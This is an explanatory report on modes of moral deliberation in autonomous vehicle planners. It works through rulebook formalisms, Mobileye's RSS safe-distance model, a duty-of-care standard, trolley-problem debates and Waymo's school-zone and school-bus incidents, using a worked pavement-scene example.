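# Rule-following, case-based and consequentialist reasoning in the moral choices of autonomous vehicles

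## What an autonomous vehicle decides and what a mode of deliberation is

An autonomous vehicle is driven by software, without a human supervising each decision. Such vehicles already carry taxi passengers in San Francisco and other cities. Waymo, which grew out of Google's 2009 self-driving car project, has completed its first 200 million autonomous miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Each mile involved choices of speed, following distance and lane position, and each choice exposed some people to slightly more danger and others to slightly less. Software can make such choices by applying rules, by weighing what is likely to happen, by following earlier cases, or by some mixture of these. In this literature, "decide" means only that the software selects one of several courses of action, not that the vehicle understands what it does.

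### From sensors to a selected trajectory

The classical design divides driving into stages. Waymo (2020) explains them through four questions that a human driver also has to answer: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? To locate themselves, the company's vehicles match live sensor data against a detailed map of kerbs, lanes and crossings, because satellite signals can weaken. Perception software classifies nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module then forecasts the paths of other road users over several seconds, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes. A planning module uses those forecasts to produce a safe and comfortable path, and a control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

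Moral questions enter mostly at the planning stage, where the planner does two jobs. It generates trajectories, which are candidate paths with their speeds over the next few seconds, and it selects one of them. It repeats both jobs several times a second, and each round is called a planning cycle. *MindDrive* (2025) observes that research has tended to favour one job at the expense of the other. Systems that build excellent candidates often choose among them with a crude scoring formula, while systems with elaborate scorers take their candidates from a simple generator. Both jobs affect the moral choice, because the planner can select only a trajectory it has generated. A vehicle that never generates a path across the centre line has excluded that option before it weighs outcomes or checks rules.

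Many newer systems replace the separate modules with a neural network that learns the whole mapping from sensor input to driving output. As Kapse (2026) recounts in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a 1989 system called ALVINN used a hidden layer of 29 units to turn a coarse camera image and a laser range image into a steering direction. Kapse's main reservation about this "end-to-end" design is that engineers find it hard to trace a bad decision to its source. Despite the label, these systems keep a good deal of internal structure, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), and are end-to-end because their developers couple the learned parts around the final plan. Waymo (2026) describes a mixed architecture, with fast sensor processing for immediate control and a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, for slower reasoning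 about complex or unusual scenes. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but the difficulty of tracing errors that Kapse reports is real, and it affects whether anyone can establish how a vehicle reached a choice.

### How ordinary driving distributes risk

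A loaded tractor-trailer at 100 km/h needs eight seconds to stop, and a passenger car needs three. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) uses these figures to argue that driving at any significant speed can never be completely safe, because nobody can reliably predict what every nearby road user will do in that time. Some risk therefore remains even with perfect sensors, and the vehicle, or its programmer in advance, must decide how much to accept and who will bear it.

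Goodall defines an ethical choice broadly, as any activity that transfers risk from one person to another. A driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room makes the cyclist safer but adds some risk for oncoming traffic and the people in the car. A driver who goes faster saves the passengers time but increases the risk to anyone who might step into the road. People do these things without noticing, and their habits vary more than software does. If every vehicle in a fleet passes a little closer to small cars than to lorries, the difference will eventually affect who gets hit.

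Reducing the total risk can also increase the risk to some road users. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that a vehicle whose planner balances the risks of all road users does best at minimising overall traffic risk, but puts itself at slightly higher risk for the benefit of others. So even an engineer who only wants to reduce injuries has to decide whose injuries the planner counts and how much weight to give those of the vehicle's own passengers.

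### Three modes of deliberation

A mode of deliberation is a procedure for selecting an action. The three modes in this report, rule-following, case-based and consequentialist reasoning, differ in what the planner uses to choose among its candidate trajectories. Suppose a vehicle is planning to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road while a car approaches from the other direction.

A rule-following planner applies standing requirements, such as leaving at least 1.5 metres beside a cyclist and staying behind a solid centre line. It selects a trajectory that meets them or, if none does, the one that violates them least according to the order of priority in a rulebook. A consequentialist planner estimates which outcomes might follow from each trajectory, how probable each outcome is and how much harm it would do. It then selects the trajectory with the best overall result, usually through a cost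 function that reduces everything to one number. A case-based planner uses past situations, stored with their morally relevant features and the decision that somebody judged right in each. It looks for one that resembles the present situation in the narrowness of the road, the cyclist and the oncoming car, and does what that precedent supports. Goodall calls this by its traditional name, casuistic reasoning, and distinguishes it from extracting rules from a set of test cases and then applying them.

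All three modes of deliberation can require prediction, but they use the forecast differently. To check the 1.5 metre rule, a planner has to forecast where the cyclist will be two seconds from now. To find the right precedent, it may need to predict whether the oncoming car will arrive in time to matter. A rule-following planner uses the forecast to check whether a trajectory complies, and the injury that might follow from a breach does not influence its choice unless the rule itself refers to that injury.

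Some rules refer to outcomes, which blurs the boundary between rule-following and consequentialist reasoning. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) defines a rule as any function that measures how badly a course of events violates some requirement, and includes passenger comfort and efficiency among the possible requirements. Under this definition, a rule against collisions that grades each violation by the speed of impact measures an outcome. Identifying a planner's mode of deliberation therefore requires looking at what it measures and how it compares the results, since the word "rule" in its documentation reveals little about either.

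### Mode, moral theory and origin

The first two modes are easily confused with moral theories because of their names. Consequentialism holds that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong, while deontology judges an act by whether it conforms to rules, regardless of its consequences. A consequentialist need not build a planner that weighs outcomes, nor a deontologist one that follows rules.

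In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) uses a distinction from the debate about utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory. A criterion of rightness explains what makes an action permissible, while a decision procedure is a method of deliberation. Someone can accept the utilitarian criterion and still think people produce better results by deliberating in terms of gratitude or beneficence than by calculating. As Bench-Capon (2019) points out in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Jeremy Bentham proposed the utilitarian calculus but did not expect anyone to work through it before every moral judgment. A consequentialist designer may therefore install simple rules, perhaps because calculation takes time or the available probabilities are poor. Conversely, a designer with deontological convictions can express some of them in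 a planner that only weighs outcomes. Keeling notes that a utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, can give a worse score to an outcome in which the vehicle kills a pedestrian than to one in which it allows a pedestrian to die. Precedents are compatible with either theory, depending on who judged the stored cases and on what grounds.

Whether a vehicle's way of deciding is explicitly programmed or learned is a separate question from which of the three modes it uses. Wongpiromsarn, for example, allows the measure of a rule's violation to come from first principles or from a learning process, and the planner applies a rule in either case. Keeling reports a standard contrast between top-down design, in which the vehicle follows explicit rules that an engineer could write out in formal logic, and bottom-up design, in which a neural network determines the action without explicit rules.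 The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich worried that ethicists assume top-down design while engineers increasingly practise bottom-up design. Keeling thinks this objection is decisive against anyone who hopes to give vehicles a ready-made algorithm for crashes.

How a network was trained is a poor guide to its mode of deliberation, as two common training methods show. In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce what human drivers did. This resembles following precedent, but the trained network does not retrieve past cases or compare their features; the examples affect its decisions only through the parameters they helped set. In reinforcement learning, which Kapse also describes, a system tries out actions and receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. Consequences shape the network during training, but that does not guarantee that it forecasts and weighs them on the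 road. In both cases, identifying the trained network's mode, if it has a recognisable one, requires examining how it behaves.

### Who does the deliberating

In Bench-Capon's account, the ethical approach in such a system belongs to its designers. The agents he discusses behave in ways that people would call ethical in a human being, but they do not model or perform ethical reasoning themselves. A deontological agent is "a mere rule follower", which neither discovers its rules nor follows them for the sake of the moral law, as Kant would have required. A consequentialist agent's designer gives it a utility function and decides how to calculate the consequences. Bench-Capon developed this account using a toy world based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, but it applies fairly easily to traffic.

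A human driver in an emergency decides under stress and with little forethought. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, stresses that an autonomous vehicle interprets its sensor data in the moment but then applies logic that a programmer wrote months or years before. The designer has time to think and consult others, and cannot later excuse the decision as a split-second reaction.

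Deliberation therefore takes place at two levels, the designers' and the vehicle's, and the two need not match. A team of engineers might spend a year weighing injury statistics, conclude that vehicles should pass schools at no more than 30 km/h, and install that limit as a rule. The vehicle then follows a rule that the team chose by weighing consequences. If a passenger asks why the vehicle slowed down, the accurate answer is "because of the speed limit near schools", while the injury statistics explain why the rule exists. In this report, "mode of deliberation" refers to the vehicle's level. The vehicle still has work to do, since its planner has to apply the rule, forecast or precedent to facts that nobody knew in advance. Bench-Capon's division is harder to apply to a vision-language model that reasons at length about an unfamiliar scene, because its developers chose the training and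 the limits but no designer wrote down the considerations it will raise. In 2019, Bench-Capon placed agents with ethical reasoning of their own in the "perhaps distant" future, and such a model does not obviously qualify as one.

### Whether crash dilemmas matter

Public discussion of the moral choices of autonomous vehicles has centred on the trolley problem. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's original case, a runaway tram will kill five workmen unless its driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the version for cars, a vehicle must hit one person or group or another. Many engineers regard the exercise as a waste of time. David Twohig, a former Waymo director, says in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) that journalists and philosophers discuss the problem but engineers do not, because engineers design the car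 so that it never gets into such a situation and never reacts too late. The article adds that Volvo Autonomous Solutions also disputes the premise. *The Trolley Problem*, by Zenzic, a British organisation that promotes self-driving vehicles, warns that an obsession with trolley cases could do real damage to the safety gains these vehicles offer.

Goodall's reply rests on the robotics concept of an inevitable collision state, in which every trajectory open to the machine ends in a collision. The roboticists who introduced the concept acknowledged that even perfect sensing cannot guarantee safety on public roads, because human drivers, pedestrians and animals behave unpredictably. In one of Goodall's examples, a distracted lorry driver approaches a vehicle from behind while it waits at a red light, so hemmed in by other cars that quick reactions won't help. A vehicle also could not treat every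 possible threat as real, because some normal manoeuvres, such as a fast approach to a queue followed by a late move into a turning lane, look identical to the start of a crash. It would constantly swerve and brake, which would create other dangers.

That refutes the claim that a well-designed vehicle can never face an unavoidable crash, but leaves open how often one occurs and whether the vehicle then has any real choice. Himmelreich, whose *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) cautions against treating trolley cases as central, questions whether it does. As Keeling summarises the argument, a vehicle slow enough to decide meaningfully will rarely be in a dilemma, while one fast enough to be in a dilemma will rarely have enough control to decide who is harmed. The hemmed-in car fits this rather well, as it can do little more than make the collision less severe.

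A second example of Goodall's fits it less well. A bus veers into the vehicle's path on a two-lane bridge, and the vehicle has three options. It can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, with moderate damage to both. Or it can try to squeeze past, which probably ends in a severe collision but avoids any crash if the bus driver corrects in time. The options differ in who bears the harm and how uncertain the outcome is, and the planner will select one whether or not anyone has thought about the choice beforehand.

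Keeling argues that trolley cases can be useful even if they never happen, because an artificial case can isolate a property that makes a moral difference. Similarly, the ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other, although no real gas is ideal. He imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The vehicle can brake and let the skid run its course, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person but saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the vehicle would have to accelerate. Most readers will object to that, so something besides the amount of harm matters. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) shows that philosophers still disagree about how far such lessons apply to traffic. Nyholm and Jilles Smids had earlier argued that reasoning about risks is categorically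 different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers that risk adds a problem without removing the old one, because a planner that weighs uncertain outcomes still needs a standard for what makes an outcome bad.

This dispute matters less to a comparison of the three modes than the amount written about it suggests. A planner that follows rules in a crash also follows rules when it picks a speed past a bus stop, and such everyday choices come up constantly. Himmelreich turned to mundane situations for this reason. Keeling mentions one in which a vehicle decides how heavily to brake when a pedestrian might step into the road.

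### The pavement scene

Wongpiromsarn gives a version of that situation with numbers, which serves as the worked example from here on. An autonomous vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) along a two-lane road. Twenty-five metres ahead, a group of pedestrians is walking along the pavement next to its lane. They will probably stay on the pavement, but a child might step out without looking, or someone might trip or decide to cross where there is no crossing. The vehicle will draw level with them in under two seconds.

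The vehicle has four candidate trajectories. It can hold its speed in the centre of its lane, as most human drivers would. It can slow down gently, at 1 m/s², so that any collision would be less severe. It can brake hard, at 4.5 m/s², and stop. Or it can hold its speed and move 1 metre out of its lane, which by assumption leaves enough room to avoid a collision even if somebody enters the road.

The pedestrians' behaviour depends partly on the vehicle's, since a pedestrian may read a slowing car as an invitation to cross. Wongpiromsarn reduces the possibilities to four scenarios. The probability is 0.98 that nobody enters the road whatever the vehicle does, 0.001 that somebody enters regardless, 0.009 that somebody enters if the vehicle slows at all, and 0.01 that somebody enters only if it decelerates at more than 3 m/s². The table combines these scenarios with the four trajectories. The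 speeds come from the standard formula for constant deceleration, assuming that braking starts at once.

| Trajectory | Speed on reaching the pedestrians | Probability that somebody enters the road |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed in lane | 15 m/s | 0.001 |
| Slow at 1 m/s² | about 13.2 m/s | 0.010 |
| Brake at 4.5 m/s² | 0 (stops after exactly 25 m) | 0.020 |
| Hold speed, move 1 m out of lane | 15 m/s | 0.001 |

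Wongpiromsarn chose illustrative probabilities so that the example could be worked through in detail. The four scenarios include only pedestrians, with no vehicle approaching in the opposite lane. But in the incident behind the example, which happened in Romania, a Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and it hit an oncoming car.

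## Following rules and resolving conflicts between them

### Prohibitions, hard constraints and soft constraints

The simplest rule-following planner uses a list of prohibitions. For the pavement scene, the list might contain only two, against hitting anyone and against leaving the lane. The planner forecasts the outcome of each trajectory, rules out any that break a prohibition and selects one of the rest. If the pedestrians are going to stay on the pavement, it rules out only the move out of the lane. The list then provides no basis for choosing to hold speed rather than make an emergency stop.

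Engineers usually fill this gap by dividing requirements into hard and soft constraints. The planner considers only trajectories that satisfy every hard constraint and picks the one that does best on soft constraints such as comfort and progress. The soft constraints keep the vehicle from stopping needlessly. But the method fails when no trajectory satisfies all the hard constraints, which sometimes happens in traffic.

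Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a vehicle while an oncoming car fills the other lane. The vehicle will hit the pedestrian at 15 m/s if it holds its speed, or at about 9.5 m/s if it brakes at 4.5 m/s², and it will hit the car if it swerves. Every trajectory breaks the hard constraint against collisions, so the planner has none left to compare on the soft constraints, and the hard constraint rules out the slower impact just as much as the faster one. Wongpiromsarn makes this objection in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*. A planner that only divides constraints into hard and soft finds no solution in such a situation, although the vehicle still has to do something.

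Rules also conflict in ordinary driving. Wongpiromsarn notes that on a highway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80, a vehicle may raise the risk of a crash either by obeying the limit or by matching the traffic. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) states that no design can generally guarantee every rule under all conditions. It attaches a penalty to each rule so that a planner can search for the smallest violation. Earlier methods in this family ranked all requirements in a single order of importance and measured each violation by how long it lasted. Duration is a suitable measure for speeding but a poor one for collisions, because a collision is brief whatever the vehicle's speed.

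### The rulebook formalism

The rulebook changed both how violations are measured and how rules are ordered. It comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, where engineers used it to specify how their cars should behave. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) dropped the idea of an infeasible situation. When every possible outcome is catastrophic, the vehicle must take the least catastrophic one. Three of the original team, Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli, published the current statement of the theory in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. The 2019 paper specified what a planner should prefer but treated the planner as a black box. The 2026 paper adds algorithms that search for the preferred plans. In a university press release, Wongpiromsarn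 says these algorithms outperform standard methods in situations where those methods fail, though this is an inventor's own assessment.

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with an order of priority among them. Each rule scores a complete course of events, including what everyone around the vehicle does, with zero for full compliance. The scoring function affects how the vehicle behaves. Censi and colleagues take a speed limit of 45 km/h as an example. If the rule returns 1 for any speeding, a vehicle that has already broken the limit can't improve its score by slowing down again. If the rule returns the time spent above the limit, the vehicle will keep that time short, and if it multiplies the time by the excess speed, the vehicle will also avoid going much too fast. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies as the score.

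The order of priority is a preorder. Every rule counts as at least as important as itself, and if A is at least as important as B and B as C, then A is at least as important as C. This permits three relations between two rules:

- Strict priority: one rule matters more than the other, as avoiding a collision matters more than using the turn signals correctly.
- Equal rank: the two matter equally. Wongpiromsarn's example is staying within the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane.
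- Incomparability: the rulebook neither ranks the two nor calls them equal. Here the example is the safety of property and the safety of animals.

From these parts follows a comparison between any two courses of events, *x* and *y*:

*x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a rule *r′* of strictly higher priority with *r′*(*x*) < *r′*(*y*).

Trajectory *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, it does better on a more important one. If *y* is not also at least as good as *x*, then *x* is strictly better. Censi and colleagues prove that this comparison is also a preorder, so a planner that uses it can never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A trajectory is optimal if no other is strictly better, and more than one may be optimal.

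Equal rank and incomparability have the same effect on this comparison. If *x* does better on one of the two rules and *y* on the other, and no higher rule decides between them, neither is better. They differ in how a developer may later change the rulebook. Censi and colleagues prove that every strict preference already in the rulebook remains if a developer adds a priority between two incomparable rules, merges two rules of equal rank into one (for instance by adding them with positive weights), or places a new rule below all the others. A developer can therefore weigh one aim against another only if somebody has declared them equal.

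Because the order can be filled in later, a legislature could fix a few priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. In Slutsky's example, the law requires that avoiding harm to humans or property come first, but lets each manufacturer decide how to rank staying in the lane against keeping away from the kerb.

Someone has to complete the ranking of the rules before the vehicle drives. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on the result that any rulebook can be completed into a single ranking without contradicting it, and that a best choice under the completed ranking is also optimal under the original rulebook. The planner can then work by elimination. It keeps the trajectories that violate the top rule least, then from those keeps the ones that violate the second rule least, and so on down the list.

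In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. They thought that every priority below human safety was open for discussion, and that engineers should not be the ones to settle the priorities concerning safety and liability.

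### The pavement scene decided by rank

For the pavement scene, Wongpiromsarn ranks collision avoidance first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come below both and are incomparable with each other. The collision rule returns the square of the speed at impact, and the lane rule returns the distance the vehicle strays from its lane. The flow rule returns the difference between the 15 m/s speed limit and the vehicle's lowest speed. The comfort rule squares any deceleration beyond a comfortable 1 m/s².

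| Trajectory | Collision | Lane keeping | Traffic flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed in lane | 225 if somebody enters, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow at 1 m/s² | 175 if somebody enters, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Hold speed, move 1 m out of lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Assume for now that the planner knows how the pedestrians will behave. If nobody will enter the road whatever the vehicle does, holding speed in the lane violates no rules and is better than every other option. It is also the best option if somebody would enter only in response to slowing, or only in response to hard braking. If any slowing would draw a pedestrian into the road, slowing gently is the worst option, because it causes the collision whose severity it was meant to reduce.

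In the remaining scenario, somebody enters anyway. Holding speed and slowing gently both lead to a collision, so the top rule eliminates them. Braking hard and moving out of the lane both avoid it, but moving out breaks the lane rule, so the car brakes. The discomfort of an emergency stop doesn't change this because comfort ranks lower.

This method gives some odd results further down the order. When nobody enters the road, it ranks moving out of the lane last, behind an emergency stop for no reason, and it would also rank a drift of one centimetre out of the lane last. Under a strict ranking, the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. Designers can make the ranking less strict by setting a threshold below which a violation does not count, but they must then justify the threshold.

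The lack of a priority between flow and comfort makes no difference here, because gentle slowing is better than the emergency stop on both. It would matter if the planner had to choose between easing down to 12 m/s at a comfortable 1 m/s² and dipping briefly to 13 m/s at 2 m/s². The first option scores 3 on flow and 0 on comfort, and the second scores 2 on flow and 1 on comfort. Neither is better overall, so the planner may take either unless the manufacturer adds a priority.

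### Fault and safe distance

A collision rule can also distinguish collisions by who causes them. Censi and colleagues describe a vehicle that meets an obstacle too late to stop and can avoid it only by crossing a double line. The vehicle crosses because avoiding a collision outranks staying in its lane. They then add an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, so that both choices end in a crash, and split the collision rule in two. The rule against collisions for which the vehicle would be at fault outranks the rule against collisions that somebody else causes.

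The team tested this on the planner of a Renault Zoe by simulating the sudden appearance of two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, approaching at 1 m/s. The Zoe was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. With a single collision rule, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. With fault ranked first, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic. Ranking fault first therefore avoided blame but led to a faster impact. Manufacturers have an obvious reason to prefer that ranking, but the people in the colliding vehicles may not.

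According to Censi and colleagues, this example fully captures the idea of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model also supplies something that the ranking takes for granted, namely a definition of fault. For one vehicle following another, it begins with a worst case. The front vehicle, travelling at *v*_f, suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, at *b*_max. The rear vehicle, travelling at *v*_r, takes a response time ρ to react and may even be accelerating at *a* in the meantime. It then brakes at no less than *b*_min. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of at least

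*d* = *v*_r·ρ + ½·*a*·ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*·ρ)² / (2·*b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2·*b*_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers before it reacts, the third its braking distance, and the last the braking distance of the front vehicle. Suppose both travel at 15 m/s, with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 4.5 and 8 m/s². The safe gap is then about 22 metres.

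RSS also prescribes a proper response for when the gap becomes unsafe. The rear vehicle must not accelerate at more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again. A rear vehicle that starts from a safe gap and does this cannot run into a front vehicle that brakes within the assumed limit. A vehicle that responds properly and still gets hit is not to blame under the model. RSS applies the same reasoning to sideways distances.

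The formula turns "keep a safe distance" into a rule that a planner can check, but it does not set the values of its parameters. If *b*_max rises from 8 to 10 m/s², the safe gap in the example grows by almost 3 metres. A fleet that assumes other vehicles brake harder will be safer in a pile-up, but other drivers will cut into the larger gaps it leaves.

Response time also affects the pavement scene. The vehicle stops in exactly 25 metres only because the example lets it brake at once. If it starts braking half a second later, it first covers 7.5 metres at full speed and reaches the pedestrians at about 8 m/s. Braking then violates the collision rule by 67.5 when somebody enters regardless, so the same ranking selects moving out of the lane instead of braking, because that still avoids the collision.

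### A duty of care to every road user

Chris Gerdes and colleagues at Stanford University base their standard on the law of negligence. Human drivers owe other people on the road a duty of care, so they must drive as a reasonably careful person would in the circumstances. Gerdes and colleagues propose that an autonomous vehicle owes the same duty to every road user. It may not fulfill its duty to one person by breaching its duty to another, so it may not steer into a cyclist who is riding lawfully to spare a pedestrian who has run into its path. Many hypothetical crash dilemmas are less difficult under this rule, because they usually involve someone who did nothing to cause the danger.

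A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how the duty differs from a numerical limit. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school there, causing minor injuries. According to preliminary federal findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the vehicle was travelling at 17 mph when the child got out of a queuing car and crossed quickly in front of it. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's statement that its vehicle braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

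That comparison starts when the child appears and holds the approach speed fixed. A reasonably careful driver who saw other children and a crossing guard might already have slowed to 10 mph. A vehicle can fail in its duty of care while keeping to the speed limit. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining how the vehicle was meant to behave around schools at drop-off time, "including but not limited to" its adherence to speed limits.

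Unlike the RSS formula, the duty covers circumstances that nobody listed in advance, but a planner cannot compute what is reasonable. Engineers have to translate the duty into rules whose violations can be measured, and a court may later decide that they translated it badly.

### Deriving rules from reasons

Laws and rulebooks do not explain why a rule should be followed. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim try to derive ethical rules for machines from what it means to act for a reason. They are responding to Anderson and Anderson, who trained a program on ethicists' judgments about medical cases and scored each option by how far it satisfied several duties. In one case, overriding a patient's refusal scored −2 for autonomy and +1 for a small benefit.

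Hooker and Kim imagine a company that has a manager jailed on false evidence because this benefits 10,000 shareholders. The program would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid this, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would benefit. Wongpiromsarn similarly objects that cost functions treat safety as one more quantity to trade off.

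Their own argument runs as follows:

1. An action has reasons as well as physical causes, which distinguishes it from mere behaviour.
2. Every action therefore follows a conditional plan: if conditions C hold, do A. The conditions must state the agent's real reasons in their most general form. An ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for his boss would also use it when late to collect his children, so his real condition is that punctuality matters to him.
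3. Reasons are universal. If C justifies A for one agent, it justifies A for everyone to whom C applies.
4. An agent may therefore adopt a plan only if she can rationally believe that it would remain possible, with her reasons intact, if everyone with the same reasons followed it. A thief who steals a watch because the shop is unguarded fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did the same.
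5. An agent must also not interfere with the coherent plans of others without their informed consent. Dragging somebody back from an empty road interferes with their plan to cross. Dragging them out of the path of an unseen car does not, because they planned to cross only if no car was coming.
6. Present machines are not agents in the full sense, but their programmers are. A machine may therefore contain only rules that its programmer could ethically adopt.

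The fourth step, which they call the generalization principle, has a formal version. A plan is generalizable only if

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) ),

where P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "it is not irrational for the agent to believe that". The principle has clear applications in traffic. Consider a vehicle programmed to drive past a queue and push in at the front because the others are waiting their turn. If every vehicle did this, there would be no orderly queue to overtake, and the plan fails.

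The argument rules out some plans but gives no way to choose among the rest. Holding speed past pedestrians because they will probably stay on the pavement passes the generalization test, since drivers already do it everywhere and pedestrians still stay on the pavement. Slowing down passes too. The ban on interference doesn't decide between the two plans either, because it applies only when the agent is rationally bound to believe that a plan interferes with someone, and a risk of one in a thousand hardly compels that belief. If every available plan fails a test, the programmer faces the same problem as with hard constraints.

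Whether a plan passes the test also depends on how the programmer describes her reasons. Hooker and Kim concede that a narrow version of the ambulance plan, limited to appointments with the boss in heavy traffic, would pass, because such cases are too rare for the city to crack down. They exclude it because they think it misstates the driver's reasons. This works for a driver whose other choices reveal what he cares about. But a programmer can write conditions as narrow as she likes, and no one can tell from the code alone whether they are her real reasons.

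The derivation also relies on more than formal consistency. It depends on a prediction about consequences, that shops would lock up their watches, and on a notion of interference that Hooker and Kim leave unanalysed because they consider it clear enough for practical purposes. Their case against expert intuition is somewhat indirect, because the research they cite compares ethicists' behaviour with their beliefs and does not test their intuitions, as Hooker and Kim acknowledge in a footnote. The argument is best read as a way to screen out rules that grant the vehicle a privilege its designer would deny to others. That danger is real when one company writes the rules for thousands of vehicles.

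### Vague rules and lawful exceptions

Legal theorists call a rule open-textured if its words clearly fit some cases but leave others uncertain. Traffic law contains many such rules. Censi and colleagues describe the rules of the road as vaguely specified. They add that a vehicle must also appear natural and fit the local driving culture, which in Boston includes an unofficial manoeuvre called the "Massachusetts left". A rulebook must assign a number to every course of events, so someone has to decide what "too close" means before the vehicle meets a doubtful case.

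Censi and colleagues propose learning parameters such as minimum clearance from observed driving, while engineers write the highest-ranked safety rules by hand. They claim that a vehicle could then adapt to local habits without compromising safety, even if someone fed it malicious data. This is plausible for clearances that rank below safety, but less convincing when the safety rule itself contains open-textured words, as in "slow down when children may run out". Whether designers learn a number from data or set it by hand, the planner applies it as strictly to borderline cases as to obvious ones.

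Lawful exceptions cause a different difficulty. In the earlier example of a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line, the vehicle behind can cross the line, squeeze past within the lane or stay behind. If it uses the order from the pavement scene and also ranks clearance above traffic flow, it stays behind for as long as the line lasts, even if the opposite lane is empty for a kilometre, because staying behind violates only the lowest rule.

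In a similar example with a stationary obstacle, Censi and colleagues avoid this by ranking a rule against getting stuck above the others. The choice between the other two options then depends on whether clearance or lane keeping ranks higher. When they tested both orders with a parked vehicle as the obstacle, the planner crossed the lane boundary if clearance ranked higher and passed close to the vehicle if lane keeping did. It is harder to say whether a cyclist riding at 10 km/h blocks the lane, because a car behind can still move, but only slowly.

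Traffic law sometimes settles a conflict between rules by stating an exception. Rule 129 of the British Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if it is necessary and the road is clear. A designer can write that exception into the lane rule, so that the manoeuvre doesn't violate it. Ranking progress above lane keeping instead is simpler, but it also lets the vehicle cross the line to overtake a cyclist riding at 15 mph, which the law forbids. Writing exceptions into the rules follows the law more closely, but it is one reason why complete coverage needs so many rules.

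### School buses in Austin

Autonomous vehicles sometimes break rules that are clear and don't conflict with any other rule. In the United States, drivers must stop and wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Waymo's vehicles repeatedly failed to do so in Atlanta and in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October 2025 after one of them drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already occurred. The Austin school district had soon documented 19, according to an email from Topka, director of the agency's Office of Defects Investigation.

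On 10 December 2025 Waymo filed a recall of its software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company states that vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its arm. The vehicles therefore often began to comply but treated the obligation as over too soon. The same report mentions features designed to keep vehicles from impeding priority vehicles. Possibly those features prompted the early departures, which would mean that two rules conflicted after all.

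By late January the district had recorded about two dozen violations, at least four of them after the software update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that its vehicles safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of these incidents had caused a collision, and that it was confident of outperforming human drivers. It also pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. The district twice asked the company to suspend its service while pupils were boarding and leaving buses, and a district spokesperson said Waymo had refused.

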